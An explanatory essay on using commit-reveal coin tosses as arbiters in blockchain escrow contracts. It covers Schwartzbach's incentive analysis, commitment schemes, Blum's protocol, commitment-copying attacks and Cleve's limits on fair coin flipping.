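# Coin-toss arbiters in two-party protocols: commit-reveal randomness and the limits of strict incentives

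## Why would anyone let a coin toss settle a dispute?

A coin-toss arbiter settles a dispute between two parties with a fair random bit and ignores the evidence. The parties generate the bit themselves by exchanging messages under a cryptographic protocol that prevents either from choosing the result. In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) proposed replacing the arbiter in a contract for trade between strangers with such a bit. He proved that neither party can then gain by cheating, though a cheater may also lose nothing.

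### The trade problem

A buyer and a seller are strangers with no practical way to sue each other. The seller owns a book that is worth 20 to him. The buyer values it at 150, and they agree on a price of 100. If the trade goes through, the buyer is better off by 50 and the seller by 80. Schwartzbach writes x for the price, y for the buyer's value and x' for the seller's, and requires y > x > x', since otherwise one of the two would have no reason to trade. The book goes by post and the money electronically, so one of them has to go first and risk getting nothing in return.

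The usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money while the book is in the post and releases it to the seller on delivery. Large online marketplaces also use reputation scores and know who the parties are. In an escrow contract, a program holds the money instead. This program is a smart contract, which runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one of them can rewrite the code or take the funds.

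Smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain cannot by default access information stored outside the network, according to *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's documentation. A contract therefore cannot check on its own whether a parcel arrived. Cryptography can tie delivery to payment for digital goods, but not for a printed book or a roof repair.

A fixed rule for complaints doesn't work either. If the program refunds every buyer who reports a missing parcel, the buyer can keep the book, report it missing and gain 150 instead of 50. If the program pays the seller regardless of complaints, he can send nothing and gain 100 instead of 80.

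The contract needs an arbiter, which is Schwartzbach's word for whatever decides a disputed trade, whether a person, a jury, a program or a coin. He measures an arbiter's quality by its error rate γ, the probability that it rules against the honest party. An arbiter that never errs has γ = 0, and a fair coin has γ = 1/2 whatever happened to the parcel. Each party also stakes a wager λ on winning the dispute, and the loser forfeits theirs.

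### Reasons to do without a human arbiter

The most obvious reason is that a third party who holds the money can steal it. Incognito Market, an online narcotics market, ran its own "bank" for users' cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*, its owner, Rui-Siang Lin, closed the site in March 2024, stole at least $1 million of those deposits, and threatened to publish users' histories unless they paid him. Abacus Market, the largest Western darknet market that accepted Bitcoin, went offline in July 2025. In *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, TRM Labs judged that the operators had probably taken users' funds, but it did not rule out a covert police seizure.

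People who buy drugs online are an extreme case of having to trust a marketplace, since they can hardly complain to the police. Schwartzbach sees a milder form of the problem in lawful marketplaces, whose owners can remove competitors' products or charge customers different prices as long as nobody notices. Moving the money into a smart contract prevents theft of deposits, but a human arbiter could still take a bribe or use information about the parties against them.

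A coin toss also saves the cost of a human arbiter, who will want to be paid for reading statements and tracking records in a dispute over a book priced at 100. In Schwartzbach's contract, the loser's wager covers that fee. Some traders want anonymity too, but proof of postage tends to carry a name and an address. Schwartzbach concludes that a coin is the only possible arbiter when trade is fully anonymous, and adds that criminals would be likely users of such a market.

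Lawyers will find the idea repellent. Samaha (2009) observes in *Randomization in Adjudication* that a judge who tossed a coin to reach a verdict would be committing one of the gravest offences against judicial duty, even though judges accept chance elsewhere, such as in lotteries that assign cases to courtrooms. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced cases reach trial, so judges' rulings are often indistinguishable from coin flips. But in such a model, the judge's attention to evidence helps keep lopsided cases out of court. A coin has no such effect, because a buyer who received the book has the same chance of winning as one whose parcel never came.

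### Payoffs, game trees and equilibrium

Whether a coin can nevertheless do the job depends on what each party stands to gain at each step. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, begins with the trade stripped of any escrow. The seller sends the item or does not. The buyer, who knows which, then pays or does not. With the prices above, the four possible endings give these payoffs, meaning each party's overall gain or loss in money:

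| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends | pays | 150 − 100 = 50 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| sends | does not pay | 150 | −20 |
| does not send | pays | −100 | 100 |
| does not send | does not pay | 0 | 0 |

The figures are based on the assumptions that everything that matters to a party has a price in money and that the parties are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. For example, a fair toss for 100 or nothing is worth 50 to them.

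A game tree shows the moves in order, with a branch for each choice and the payoffs at the tips. Game theorists predict play by starting at the tips and working back, a method called backward induction. A buyer who has the book gets 50 by paying and 150 by not paying, so does not pay. A buyer without the book gets −100 by paying and 0 by not paying, so does not pay either. The seller foresees this and keeps the book, since sending it would give −20 and keeping it gives 0. Both end with a payoff of 0, although a completed trade would have given them 130 in total.

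Now suppose a buyer who keeps the book without paying for it must pay a fine of 130, which goes to neither party. Her payoff from cheating drops from 150 to 20, so she prefers to pay for the book and get 50. The seller foresees that too, sends the book and earns 80.

A strategy specifies what a party does at every point where she might have to move, including points that play never reaches. Unreached points matter because a party can plan a bad move there without ever having to make it. Suppose the buyer plans never to pay, whether or not she would be fined, and the seller therefore never sends the book. Neither can do better by changing only their own plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But the buyer's plan is an empty threat, because once she had the book, she would rather pay than lose 30.

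A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no party can gain by deviating at any point in the game, even one that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten proposed the concept in 1965 (Rasmusen 2005, *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*). In a finite game where the players always know all earlier moves, backward induction finds exactly these equilibria. The game with the fine of 130 has one such equilibrium, in which the seller sends the book and the buyer pays if and only if it has arrived.

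### Strict and weak incentives

If the fine is 100 instead of 130, a buyer with the book gets 50 whether she pays or cheats. Paying is then only a weak best response, because cheating does equally well. Under the fine of 130, paying was a strict best response, better than cheating by 30.

When the buyer is indifferent, a threat never to pay no longer goes against her interest at any point, so "never send, never pay" becomes a subgame perfect equilibrium alongside honest trade. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, makes the same point with a firm that considers entering a market and an incumbent that may fight it. When the incumbent does worse by fighting than by giving way, the only subgame perfect equilibrium has the firm enter and the incumbent give way. If the incumbent's payoff from fighting rises by one unit, so that it equals the payoff from giving way, there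 is also an equilibrium in which the firm stays out for fear of a fight.

The seller of the book has to guess how likely an indifferent buyer is to pay, because he cannot work this out from the payoffs. If he guesses a probability of p, he expects sending the book to earn him 80p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds one fifth.

Schwartzbach's two notions of security follow this divide. A protocol has weak security if the honest strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, even if other such equilibria exist or a party can deviate without lowering its payoff. It has strong security with margin ε if honest play is the only subgame perfect equilibrium and any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff by at least ε.

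The formal version of the second demand uses approximate equilibria. In a subgame perfect ε′-equilibrium, no party can gain more than ε′ by deviating at any point. Strong security requires that no dishonest set of strategies is such an equilibrium for any ε′ below ε.

When the fine is 130, a dishonest move costs the buyer 30 if she has the book and 100 if she pays for a book that never came, and it costs the seller 80. The margin ε is the smallest of these, 30. With a fine of 100 the game is only weakly secure, and with a fine of 99 it is not even that, because cheating then pays 51 and honesty pays 50.

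Designers want the margin because a model's payoffs leave things out, such as the spite and revenge that Schwartzbach mentions. Suppose the buyer dislikes the seller enough to count a tenth of his losses as her own gain. If she keeps the book without paying, his payoff falls from 80 to −20, which gives her satisfaction worth 10. That is enough to make her cheat under the fine of 100, but not under the fine of 130.

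Rasmusen puts the same one-tenth malice into a model of a weak lawsuit. Without malice, the plaintiff loses 7 by going to trial and only 3 by giving up, so he gives up. Malice adds 6 to the value of a trial, which makes his threat to go to court credible. Carelessness has a similar effect, since an indifferent party has no reason to guard against her own slips. Any small outside gain does too. For example, an otherwise indifferent buyer refuses to pay if paying involves a transaction fee of 1 and refusing does not.

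Rasmusen thinks weak equilibria bother beginners more than they should. In another of his lawsuit models, the plaintiff offers to settle for 60, which leaves the defendant indifferent, and the defendant accepts. Anyone who dislikes this can have the plaintiff offer 59.99 instead, so that the defendant strictly prefers to accept. Osborne finds it reasonable to rely on an indifferent opponent if hundreds of earlier opponents have all behaved well.

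Neither defence carries over easily to a coin-toss arbiter. Strangers who trade once under pseudonyms may have no such record. Raising the fine from 100 to 101 removes the buyer's indifference, but the fine requires somebody who knows whether the book arrived. Schwartzbach proved that his contract can have strong security if and only if γ is below 1/2. For a coin toss, γ is exactly 1/2, so no wager gives strong security, though a wager equal to the price gives weak security.

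### From Blum's judge to Schwartzbach's coin

The coin-toss protocol in this scheme predates the contract by about four decades. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes Alice and Bob, who are newly divorced, live in different cities, and want to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads over the phone and rely on Alice to report the result. In the protocol, Alice first sends a number that fixes her secret choice without disclosing it, Bob then makes his guess, and Alice reveals her choice.

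The mathematics prevents Alice and Bob from biasing a completed toss, but it doesn't prevent the loser from refusing to finish. Alice might see Bob's guess, dislike the result and pretend that his message never came. Blum therefore had the parties sign their messages and let them turn to a court if needed, partly "to force an adversary to complete the protocol". He wrote that "the judge should be viewed as a computer" and wanted the judge's procedure to be mechanical enough to program, to save money.

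In Blum's protocol, a coin toss decides who gets a car, and a judge makes sure the toss takes place. The judge doesn't have to find out who deserves the car, only whether the parties followed the rules of the toss, which signed messages can prove. In Schwartzbach's contract, the coin replaces the judge and decides who gets the money. The program does the enforcing, so a party who stops responding loses the dispute. That dispute may be over whether a book arrived, which signed messages can't prove.

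The reversal raises two questions, one in cryptography and one in game theory. How can two people who distrust each other, and who now have 100 and a wager at stake, produce a coin toss that neither can bias? And what do the parties give up when the arbiter ignores the evidence?

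## How can two parties who distrust each other produce a fair random bit?

A buyer says a book never came, the seller says he posted it, and a coin toss has to settle the dispute. They agree that 1 means the seller wins and 0 means the buyer wins. Neither will accept a coin that the other tosses out of sight. Instead, each can pick a bit, and they can combine the two by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Changing either bit changes the result, so neither party controls it if each picks without knowing the other's choice.

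### Why announcing bits in turn fails

Suppose the seller announces his bit first and the buyer wants the XOR of the two bits to be 0. She wins every time by announcing the same bit, since 0 ⊕ 0 = 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The seller can't prove that she cheated, because an honest buyer would have picked that bit half the time. Ribeiro's *A first look at cryptography beyond encryption* gives the telephone version, in which Bob wants a 1 and always answers with the opposite of Alice's bit. Reversing the order gives the seller the same advantage. Announcing at the same moment doesn't work on a blockchain either, because transactions wait in a public queue before the network records them, and anyone can read a bit there and respond to it.

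More rounds of messages don't help. *Computational Hardness of Optimal Fair Computation* notes that, without cryptography, one of the two parties can always force a result with certainty, as in a two-player zero-sum game. Backward induction shows why for any protocol that ends after a limited number of messages, all seen by both parties, with a result of 0 or 1. Before the last message, either its sender can choose a message that gives the result they want, or every possible message gives the result the other party wants. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, back to the start. So from the start, either the seller can force a 1 whatever the buyer sends, or the buyer can force a 0 whatever the seller sends.

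But the argument assumes that the cheater can work back through the whole tree, which may take more computing power than anyone has. A fair toss by messages alone has to rely on the cheater's limited computing power.

### Commitments

*Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) explains the remedy with a padlocked box. The seller writes his bit on paper, locks it in the box, and gives the box to the buyer but keeps the key. He hands over the key only after the buyer announces her bit. He can't change what is on the paper because she has the box, and she can't read it before choosing because he has the key.

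A commitment, the digital form of the locked box, is a message that fixes a value without showing it. The sender can later open it to prove what the value was. A commitment must be hiding, meaning the receiver cannot read the value before the sender opens it, and binding, meaning the sender cannot open it to a different value.

The standard efficient commitment scheme, described in *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024), uses a hash function. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, always the same string for the same text. With a good one, such as SHA-256, which outputs 256 bits, there is no practical way to recover the text from the output or to find two texts with the same output. To commit to the bit 1, the seller draws a long random string r, puts 1 in front of it, hashes the combined string and sends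 the hash, C. To open C, he sends 1 and r. The buyer hashes them and checks that she gets C.

Without r, the commitment would hide nothing, because the buyer could hash "0" and "1" and see which result matches. ConsenSys' *Public on-chain Data* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the bare hash of "rock" is always the same string, beginning 10977e4d, so an opponent who has seen it before knows the move. Keybase (2019), a messaging service that added coin flips to its chat program, gives an example of the solution, in which Alice hashes a sentence that includes both her call of heads and a rude remark about her friend's lasagna. The friend cannot guess the remark, so she cannot test the two possible calls.

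An insult is too easy to guess to serve as the secret string r, which should be long and random. If r has only 20 bits, the receiver can try every string with both bits, which takes about two million hashes and almost no time. If r has 256 bits, as in Keybase's software, the same search takes 2²⁵⁷ hashes, a number with 78 digits. Commitments that don't use hashing need randomness too. If a binding commitment depends only on the bit, then 0 and 1 have different commitments, and the receiver can compute both in advance.

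Binding depends on how hard it is to find a collision, which is two texts with the same hash. The seller could change his bit only if he had two strings, r and r′, such that 0 followed by r and 1 followed by r′ have the same hash. *Design Patterns which Facilitate Message Digest Collision Attacks on Blockchains* (2018) considers a proposal for Ethereum under which the computers that produce blocks would commit to random values by hashing them and then combine the values by XOR. A participant who could find collisions could prepare two values that fit one commitment, then wait to see which served him better before revealing it.

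Damgård and Nielsen show that no commitment sent by ordinary messages can both hide the bit and bind the sender against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose the seller has committed to 0 with C. If no string opens C to 1, a buyer with unlimited power could learn the bit by trying every string. If such a string exists, a seller with unlimited power could find it and open C to 1 instead. A designer can therefore make one property unconditional, but the other must depend on a problem that is too hard to solve in practice.

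Damgård and Nielsen's first example makes binding unconditional. The seller picks a random number whose last binary digit is his bit and encrypts it with his own public key under RSA, a common encryption system. Only one number encrypts to that ciphertext, so no amount of computing lets him change his bit, but a buyer who broke RSA could read it.

Quantum communication alone doesn't remove the limit. Dunnill and Doosti (2026), in *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions*, get both properties without a computational assumption by adding a physical device that nobody can open, copy or tamper with. They leave open how to build a truly tamper-proof device.

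### The toss inside the escrow contract

Schwartzbach builds the coin-toss arbiter from one commitment and one plain bit. At this point, the contract holds the price x and a wager λ from each party. The toss has six steps:

1. The seller draws a random bit b_S and a random string r.
2. He computes the commitment C from b_S and r and submits C to the contract.
3. The buyer draws a random bit b_B and submits it in the clear.
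4. The seller submits b_S and r.
5. The contract checks that b_S and r are a valid opening of C. If they are, it sets b = b_S ⊕ b_B. If they are not, it sets b = 0.
6. If b = 1, the contract pays x + λ to the seller. Otherwise, it pays x + λ to the buyer.

Suppose the price and each party's wager are both 100. The seller draws a 1 and a random string, and submits the hash of the two. The buyer sees the hash, which doesn't reveal the seller's bit, and draws a 0. The seller then sends his 1 and his string, and the contract checks that they hash to the value he submitted and computes 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. It pays the seller 200, which is the price plus his own wager. The buyer's wager goes to neither of them. If she had drawn a 1, the XOR would have been 0 and she would have received the 200.

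| Seller's bit | Buyer's bit | XOR | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | buyer |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | seller |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | seller |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | buyer |

The buyer doesn't need to commit, because the seller's bit is already fixed when she posts hers. The seller learns the result first, since he can compute the XOR as soon as her bit arrives. If he has lost, he can claim the other bit in step 4, but unless he has a string that makes that bit fit C, the opening is invalid and counts as 0, which means he loses. He can also send nothing, but under the contract a party that times out forfeits the dispute.

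The seller has to draw a new string for every dispute, because the old one is on the public record after step 4 and a later buyer could try it with both bits.

### Why the result is a fair coin

The XOR of two bits is uniform, meaning equally likely to be 0 or 1, if at least one of the bits is uniform and independent of the other. Suppose the buyer's bit is uniform and the seller picks 1 with some probability p, which can be anything. The result is 1 if the seller has 0 and the buyer 1, or the seller has 1 and the buyer 0. Independence lets us multiply the probabilities:

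Pr[b = 1] = (1 − p) × ½ + p × ½ = ½

The p cancels, so a seller who picks 1 nine times out of ten, or every time, still wins each toss with probability 1/2. The same holds if the seller's bit is uniform and the buyer picks hers however she likes. The toss is therefore fair if at least one party is honest, which here means only drawing one's own bit uniformly at random.

The proof requires the two bits to be independent. If the buyer could always match the seller's bit, both bits could be uniform and their XOR would still be 0 every time. The commitment's hiding and binding properties each prevent one party from making its bit depend on the other's.

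When the seller is honest, the buyer could try to cheat by choosing her bit after seeing C. Because the commitment is hiding, C gives her no usable information about b_S, so her bit is independent of his, whatever rule she uses to choose it. When the buyer is honest, the seller could try to cheat by choosing how to open C after seeing her bit. Because the commitment is binding, only one bit can open C, and C was recorded before she drew hers, so his bit can't depend on hers.

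If both parties cheat, the protocol promises nothing about the result, but then there is nobody left to protect.

### When the commitment is imperfect

Real commitments leave each party some tiny chance of cheating. The table above shows that the buyer wins exactly when her bit equals the seller's. If a flaw in the commitment lets her guess his bit with probability ½ + δ, she can post that guess and win with the same probability.

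For the seller, suppose that with probability β he has valid openings for both bits. In that case he waits for the buyer's bit and opens whichever one wins. Otherwise he has a single opening, and her random bit gives him an even chance:

Pr[seller wins] = β × 1 + (1 − β) × ½ = ½ + β/2

A buyer with δ = 0.01 wins 51% of tosses, and a seller with β = 0.01 wins 50.5%. The seller gains only half of β because half the time his first opening would have won anyway, so a second doesn't help him.

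Dunnill and Doosti reach the same bounds with a more general measure of binding, the sum of a cheating committer's probabilities of opening to 0 and to 1. This sum is at most 1 for a perfect scheme and at most 1 + ε for an imperfect one. Since the other party's random bit decides which opening he needs, he succeeds with probability at most ½(1 + ε). They measure hiding by how well the receiver can tell commitments to 0 from commitments to 1, and an advantage of ε adds at most ε/2 to her chance of winning. Laur's *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping* gives a looser bound. If at least one party is honest and nobody stops early, the probability of a 1 differs from ½ by no more than the larger of the binding and hiding errors.

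In the escrow contract, even a small bias in the seller's favor can make it profitable for him to contest a valid complaint. Suppose he never sent the book and faces a complaint. If he concedes, he ends with 0. If he contests it and stakes 100, he wins or loses 100, which averages 0 with a fair coin. At β = 0.01, the average is 50.5 − 49.5 = 1, so he does better by contesting.

With a sound hash function, the bias is far too small to matter. Damgård and Nielsen warn that the usual security proofs describe what happens as keys and strings grow longer, so a user still has to check the sizes he plans to use. If SHA-256 is treated as a random function, a seller who computed 2⁸⁰ hashes, about a trillion trillion, would find a usable collision with probability of roughly 2⁻⁹⁸, or 3 in 10³⁰. A buyer who spent the same effort guessing r would have an even smaller chance of success.

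The buyer also has less time, since she must finish between the seller's commitment and her own deadline. The seller can start searching years before the trade, and because everyone uses the same hash function, one collision would win him every later toss in which the buyer draws her bit honestly. Some commitment schemes remove this head start by making the sender use a new public key that the receiver generates.

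### Blum's construction

Blum's first version used an idealised function f rather than a hash function. Nobody can invert f, and its output gives no hint about any simple property of the input. Alice picks a number x and sends f(x), Bob guesses whether x is even or odd, and Alice sends x to show whether he was right. Blum doubted that anyone would find such a function and thought it might not exist. He replaced it with a function that maps exactly two inputs to each output, one with the property and one without. Bob then cannot tell which of the two Alice chose, however much he computes.

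His function squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by n, an operation called squaring modulo n. Here n is the product of two large primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In a toy case, n = 7 × 11 = 77. If Alice picks 9, she computes 81, subtracts 77 and sends Bob 4. The number 4 has four square roots modulo 77, which are 2, 9, 68 and 75. These form two pairs whose members differ only in sign, since 75 is −2 and 68 is −9, so the function is two-to-one if we count each pair once.

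The Jacobi symbol, a value of +1 or −1 that anyone can compute quickly from the number and n, distinguishes the pairs. It is +1 for 9 and 68, and −1 for 2 and 75. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number. She then reveals her number, 9, and Bob checks that its square gives 4 and computes the symbol himself.

To cheat when Bob guesses right, Alice would have to switch to a root from the other pair. If she knew such a root, she could factor n, because the greatest common divisor of n and the difference between two roots from different pairs is a prime factor of n. For example, the roots 9 and 2 differ by 7 and add up to 11, and these are the prime factors of 77. Alice can therefore cheat only if she can factor n, which Blum assumed to be infeasible when the primes have 80 digits each. In 1980, he estimated that a thousand of the fastest computers working for five years could factor no more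 than a negligible share of such numbers.

Bob chooses n and knows its factors, so he can compute all four roots, but he can't tell which one Alice picked. He could still cheat by choosing an n for which all the roots of a square have the same symbol, because any root he computed would then give him the answer. Blum's protocol includes a test to prevent this. Bob sends 80 squares, Alice replies with 80 random signs, and for each square Bob must produce a root whose symbol has the sign she asked for. If he had chosen such an n, he would have an even chance of meeting each request and would pass the whole test with probability 2⁻⁸⁰.

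This protocol has all the parts of commit-and-XOR. Alice's symbol is the secret bit, the square is the commitment, and the root she reveals is the opening. Bob's guess is the bit posted in the clear. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, his guess is right when the XOR is 0, just as the buyer in Schwartzbach's contract wins when she names the seller's bit.

The two versions differ in their assumptions. Blum's hiding is unconditional and his binding depends on factoring being hard, whereas the hash commitment depends on the hash function for both properties. Blum limited court claims to five years after n was published, because Alice could fool a judge once the factors were known. The escrow contract needs no such limit because it checks the opening when the seller sends it and pays immediately, so a collision found a year later cannot affect the payment.

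### Copying when both parties commit

In another common design, both parties commit and then both open their commitments. This looks more symmetrical and extends easily to groups, where each member commits to a number and everyone takes the XOR of the numbers. However, it lets a cheater copy another party's commitment.

Suppose the buyer waits for the seller's commitment C and submits the same C as her own, without knowing which bit is inside. When the seller opens C by sending b_S and r, she sends the same b_S and r, which also open her commitment. The XOR of a bit with itself is always 0, so she wins every time without breaking the hiding or binding property. Dwork and Naor say in *Non-Malleability* that the secrecy of Alice's value does not make Bob's value independent of it, and the proof of fairness needs independence.

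Revelry's *Rigging RANDAO* reports this flaw in Keybase's coin flipper and in the code of RANDAO, a random number generator for Ethereum contracts. Keybase had participants sign their commitments, but a signature on a copied commitment is still valid, because it shows who sent the message and not whether the sender knows the secret. Larger groups had relied on the rule that one honest member is enough for a fair result, and copying defeats that rule too. If Bob copies Alice's commitment to a number A and Charlie commits to C, the result is A ⊕ A ⊕ C = C, which Charlie chose. By the paper's calculation, half of the participants can force the result to zero in this way, and one more cheater lets them choose it.

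Games and votes are open to the same trick. CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025) records a finding from a code-review contest that a player could tie every round by copying the opponent's hash from the queue of pending transactions and later copying the opening. *Secrets, Integrity and Imitation*, a post on the security company OpenZeppelin's forum, describes an audited voting contract in which a voter could duplicate another voter's ballot without knowing its contents.

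Keybase and RANDAO fixed the flaw by rejecting duplicate commitments. That stops the simple attack, but a copy that reaches the contract first blocks the original. In the other two cases, the fix was to include the sender's blockchain address in the hash, so the seller commits with the hash of his bit, his string and his address. When the buyer tries to open a copy, the contract recomputes the hash with her address in place of his, and the result does not match. To succeed, she would need a different text with the same hash, which is as hard to find as breaking the binding property.

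An address helps only if nobody can alter a commitment in transit, which some schemes allow. In an example from Dwork and Naor, Alice and Bob each send an encrypted bit to a judge, who decrypts both and announces the XOR. Under Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's encryption system, a 0 becomes a random square modulo n and a 1 becomes a random non-square of a particular kind, and only someone who knows the factors of n can tell them apart. Bob can multiply Alice's message by a random square to get a new encryption of the same bit, or by a suitable non-square to get an encryption of the opposite bit. A check for duplicates would miss the new message because it looks nothing like hers. Bob can therefore force the XOR to be 0 or 1 without learning Alice's bit. Dwork and Naor call a scheme non-malleable if it prevents this kind of attack, meaning that a message doesn't help an attacker produce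 a different one with related content.

The OpenZeppelin post describes a similar weakness in a second contract, which encrypted each vote by XORing it with a secret key. Adding the voter's address before encryption would not have been enough, because an attacker who knew the address could replace it with his own inside the encrypted text and leave the copied vote intact. The post suggests appending a hash of the vote and address together, since an attacker who doesn't know the vote can't compute the matching hash for his own address.

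Schwartzbach's protocol avoids these attacks because the buyer never submits a commitment. She has to post a plain 0 or 1, and copying a value she can't read wouldn't help her choose. Having both parties commit wouldn't help them, since whoever opens second would still see the result before opening.

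## What happens if a party refuses to reveal its bit?

The seller learns the result of the toss first, and if he has lost, cryptography cannot force him to open his commitment. The contract therefore needs a rule for what happens if he does not reveal his bit, and the fairness of the toss depends on that rule.

### Tossing again

Suppose the contract could replace an abandoned toss with a fresh fair coin. A cheating seller opens his commitment when he has won, which happens half the time. When he has lost, he stays silent, and the fresh coin gives him a second even chance:

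Pr[seller wins] = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

The bias of a toss is the distance between 1/2 and the probability of a result, so here it is 1/4. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2018) gives the same figure for Blum's protocol when the honest party must output a bit whatever the other party does.

With the price and both wagers at 100, this bias breaks the escrow contract. With a fair coin, a seller who never sent the book breaks even on average by contesting. With the bias, he wins 100 three times in four and loses 100 otherwise, an average gain of 50. The buyer, who has already paid 100, ends with 0 if she wins the toss and −200 if she loses it. Against this seller she averages −150, so she would do better to accept the loss of 100 than to complain.

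Restarting the whole protocol each time a party refuses to reveal is even worse. A seller who may refuse k times loses only if he loses k + 1 tosses in a row. With five restarts, he wins with probability 63/64.

### Cleve's theorem

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no two-party protocol can eliminate this bias. In any r-round protocol where each party sends one message per round and two honest parties finish with the same bit with probability at least ½ + ε, one party can bias the other's result by at least ε/(4r + 1). If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the cheater only has to run the honest program and choose when to stop sending messages.

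The proof tracks each party's fallback bit at every point in the protocol, which is the result that party would settle on if it heard nothing more from the other. Before the first message the two fallback bits are independent, so if they are fair coins they agree with probability 1/2. At the end they always agree. The protocol has 2r messages, so at least one of them must raise the probability of agreement by 1/(4r) or more.

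Suppose the seller sends that message and wants the result to be 1. He computes his own fallback before deciding whether to send it. If his fallback is 1, he sends the message and stops, which leaves the buyer with her new fallback, the one more likely to match his. If it is 0, he stops without sending, which leaves her with her old fallback, the one less likely to match his. Both choices push her result towards 1. A seller who wants a 0 does the reverse. The biases of these two strategies add up to exactly the rise in agreement, so one of them is at least half that rise, or 1/(8r). Cleve's bound is slightly smaller because he also allows for a first fallback that isn't a fair coin.

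The argument is simplest for the commit-and-XOR toss with a fresh coin as its fallback, where the entire rise from ½ to 1 happens when the seller opens its commitment. The two biases are ¼ each, as calculated above, and add up to ½.

A protocol can do better by spreading the rise over many messages. Cleve describes an older design in which the parties toss r coins in turn and take the majority. One party learns each result first, and if that party stops responding, the other finishes the series with random bits. A cheater can therefore spoil only one toss, which matters only when the rest of the series is nearly tied, so the bias is of order 1/√r. With 101 tosses, a seller who stops at the first toss he loses wins the series about 54% of the time.

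More than twenty years later, Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, reduced the bias to order 1/r, which matches Cleve's bound up to a constant factor. Their protocol can be described with an imaginary dealer who secretly picks one of the r rounds at random. In each round before that one, the dealer gives each party a separate random bit unrelated to the result. From the chosen round onwards, both parties get the same random bit, which is the result. If one party stops, the other keeps its bit from the previous round.

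Stopping before the secret round gains a cheater nothing, because the other party is left with a random bit. Stopping after it gains him nothing either, because the other party already has the result. He gains only by stopping in the secret round, after he has seen the result but before the other party has, and he cannot recognise that round. If he stops at the first bit he dislikes, he stops in the secret round with probability about 1/r. The other party's random bit is then the one he wants half the time, so he gains about 1/(2r).

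In practice, the parties can do without the dealer. They first compute the dealer's list jointly, with each bit split into two shares so that neither party can read it without the other's share. They then exchange shares round by round. The full r-round protocol has a bias of at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c. Cleve's bound implies that any protocol needs at least 13 rounds to get the bias down to 1%, and this one needs about 25 plus a constant.

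The construction assumes oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets the one she chooses, without the sender learning which. This is a stronger assumption than the majority protocol's, which requires only a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. Haitner and colleagues showed that a stronger assumption is probably unavoidable. For any fixed number of rounds r, a toss with a bias well below 1/√r would also let two strangers agree on a secret key over a public line, at least for infinitely many key sizes.

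Even the best of these protocols is poorly suited to selling a book. With a bias of 1%, it takes about fifty messages on the blockchain, and a seller who never sent the book still makes 2 on average by contesting.

### Strong fairness, weak fairness and forfeiture

Cleve's theorem rules out what cryptographers call strong fairness, under which a cheating party cannot bias the coin in any direction. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that Blum asked only for a toss that a cheating party cannot bias in its own favour. This property is now known as weak fairness, and it allows a party to make itself lose.

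A forfeiture rule is enough to achieve this. In Blum's protocol, as Wu, Asharov and Shi describe it in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, a player who stops or gives an invalid opening loses and the other wins. Schwartzbach's contract has the same rule.

If the seller stops before the buyer posts her bit, he gives up an even chance of winning and accepts a certain loss. After she posts it, he can see whether he has won. If he has lost, he loses his wager whether he stays silent or opens honestly. If he has won, he forfeits 200 by staying silent. The buyer sends only one message and knows nothing about the result when she sends it, so she also gives up an even chance if she stays silent. Neither party can raise their own probability of winning above ½.

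The toss is still far from strongly fair. A seller who never opens his commitment makes the result 0 every time, a bias of ½, which is twice what he could achieve against the fresh coin. But all of that bias favors the buyer. Schwartzbach concedes that the protocol is unsatisfactory from a cryptographer's point of view, and argues that this does no harm here because a seller who aborts loses the dispute.

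The argument works because each party's preference is known. The contract pays 200 to one or the other, so a result of 1 is good for the seller and bad for the buyer, and whatever one gives up goes to the other. *Protocols for Quantum Weak Coin Flipping* makes the same distinction in the quantum setting, where weak coin flipping is for parties with known, opposite preferences and strong coin flipping is for parties who don't know each other's preferences.

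Suppose two friends toss a coin over the phone to choose between two films, and neither is sure which film the other prefers. They have to guess which film would penalise a friend who refuses to open her commitment. If they guess wrong, she gets her favourite every time, because she can open when the coin lands her way and refuse when it doesn't.

### Silence that nobody chose

A contract can detect that a message hasn't arrived, but not why. A seller therefore forfeits whether he deliberately withholds his bit, his connection fails, or he loses the random string he needs to open his commitment.

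The other party may also cause the silence. Moran and colleagues justify strong fairness partly on the grounds that an attacker who controls the channel could block the messages. On a blockchain, block producers choose which pending transactions to include, and someone could pay them to leave one out. If the seller's opening appears in the public queue and shows that the buyer has lost, she could offer up to 200 to keep it out, because she collects 200 instead of nothing if it misses its deadline. The seller could try to block the buyer's bit in the same way, but he would have to act before knowing the result. Turning an even chance into a certain win is worth 100 to him.

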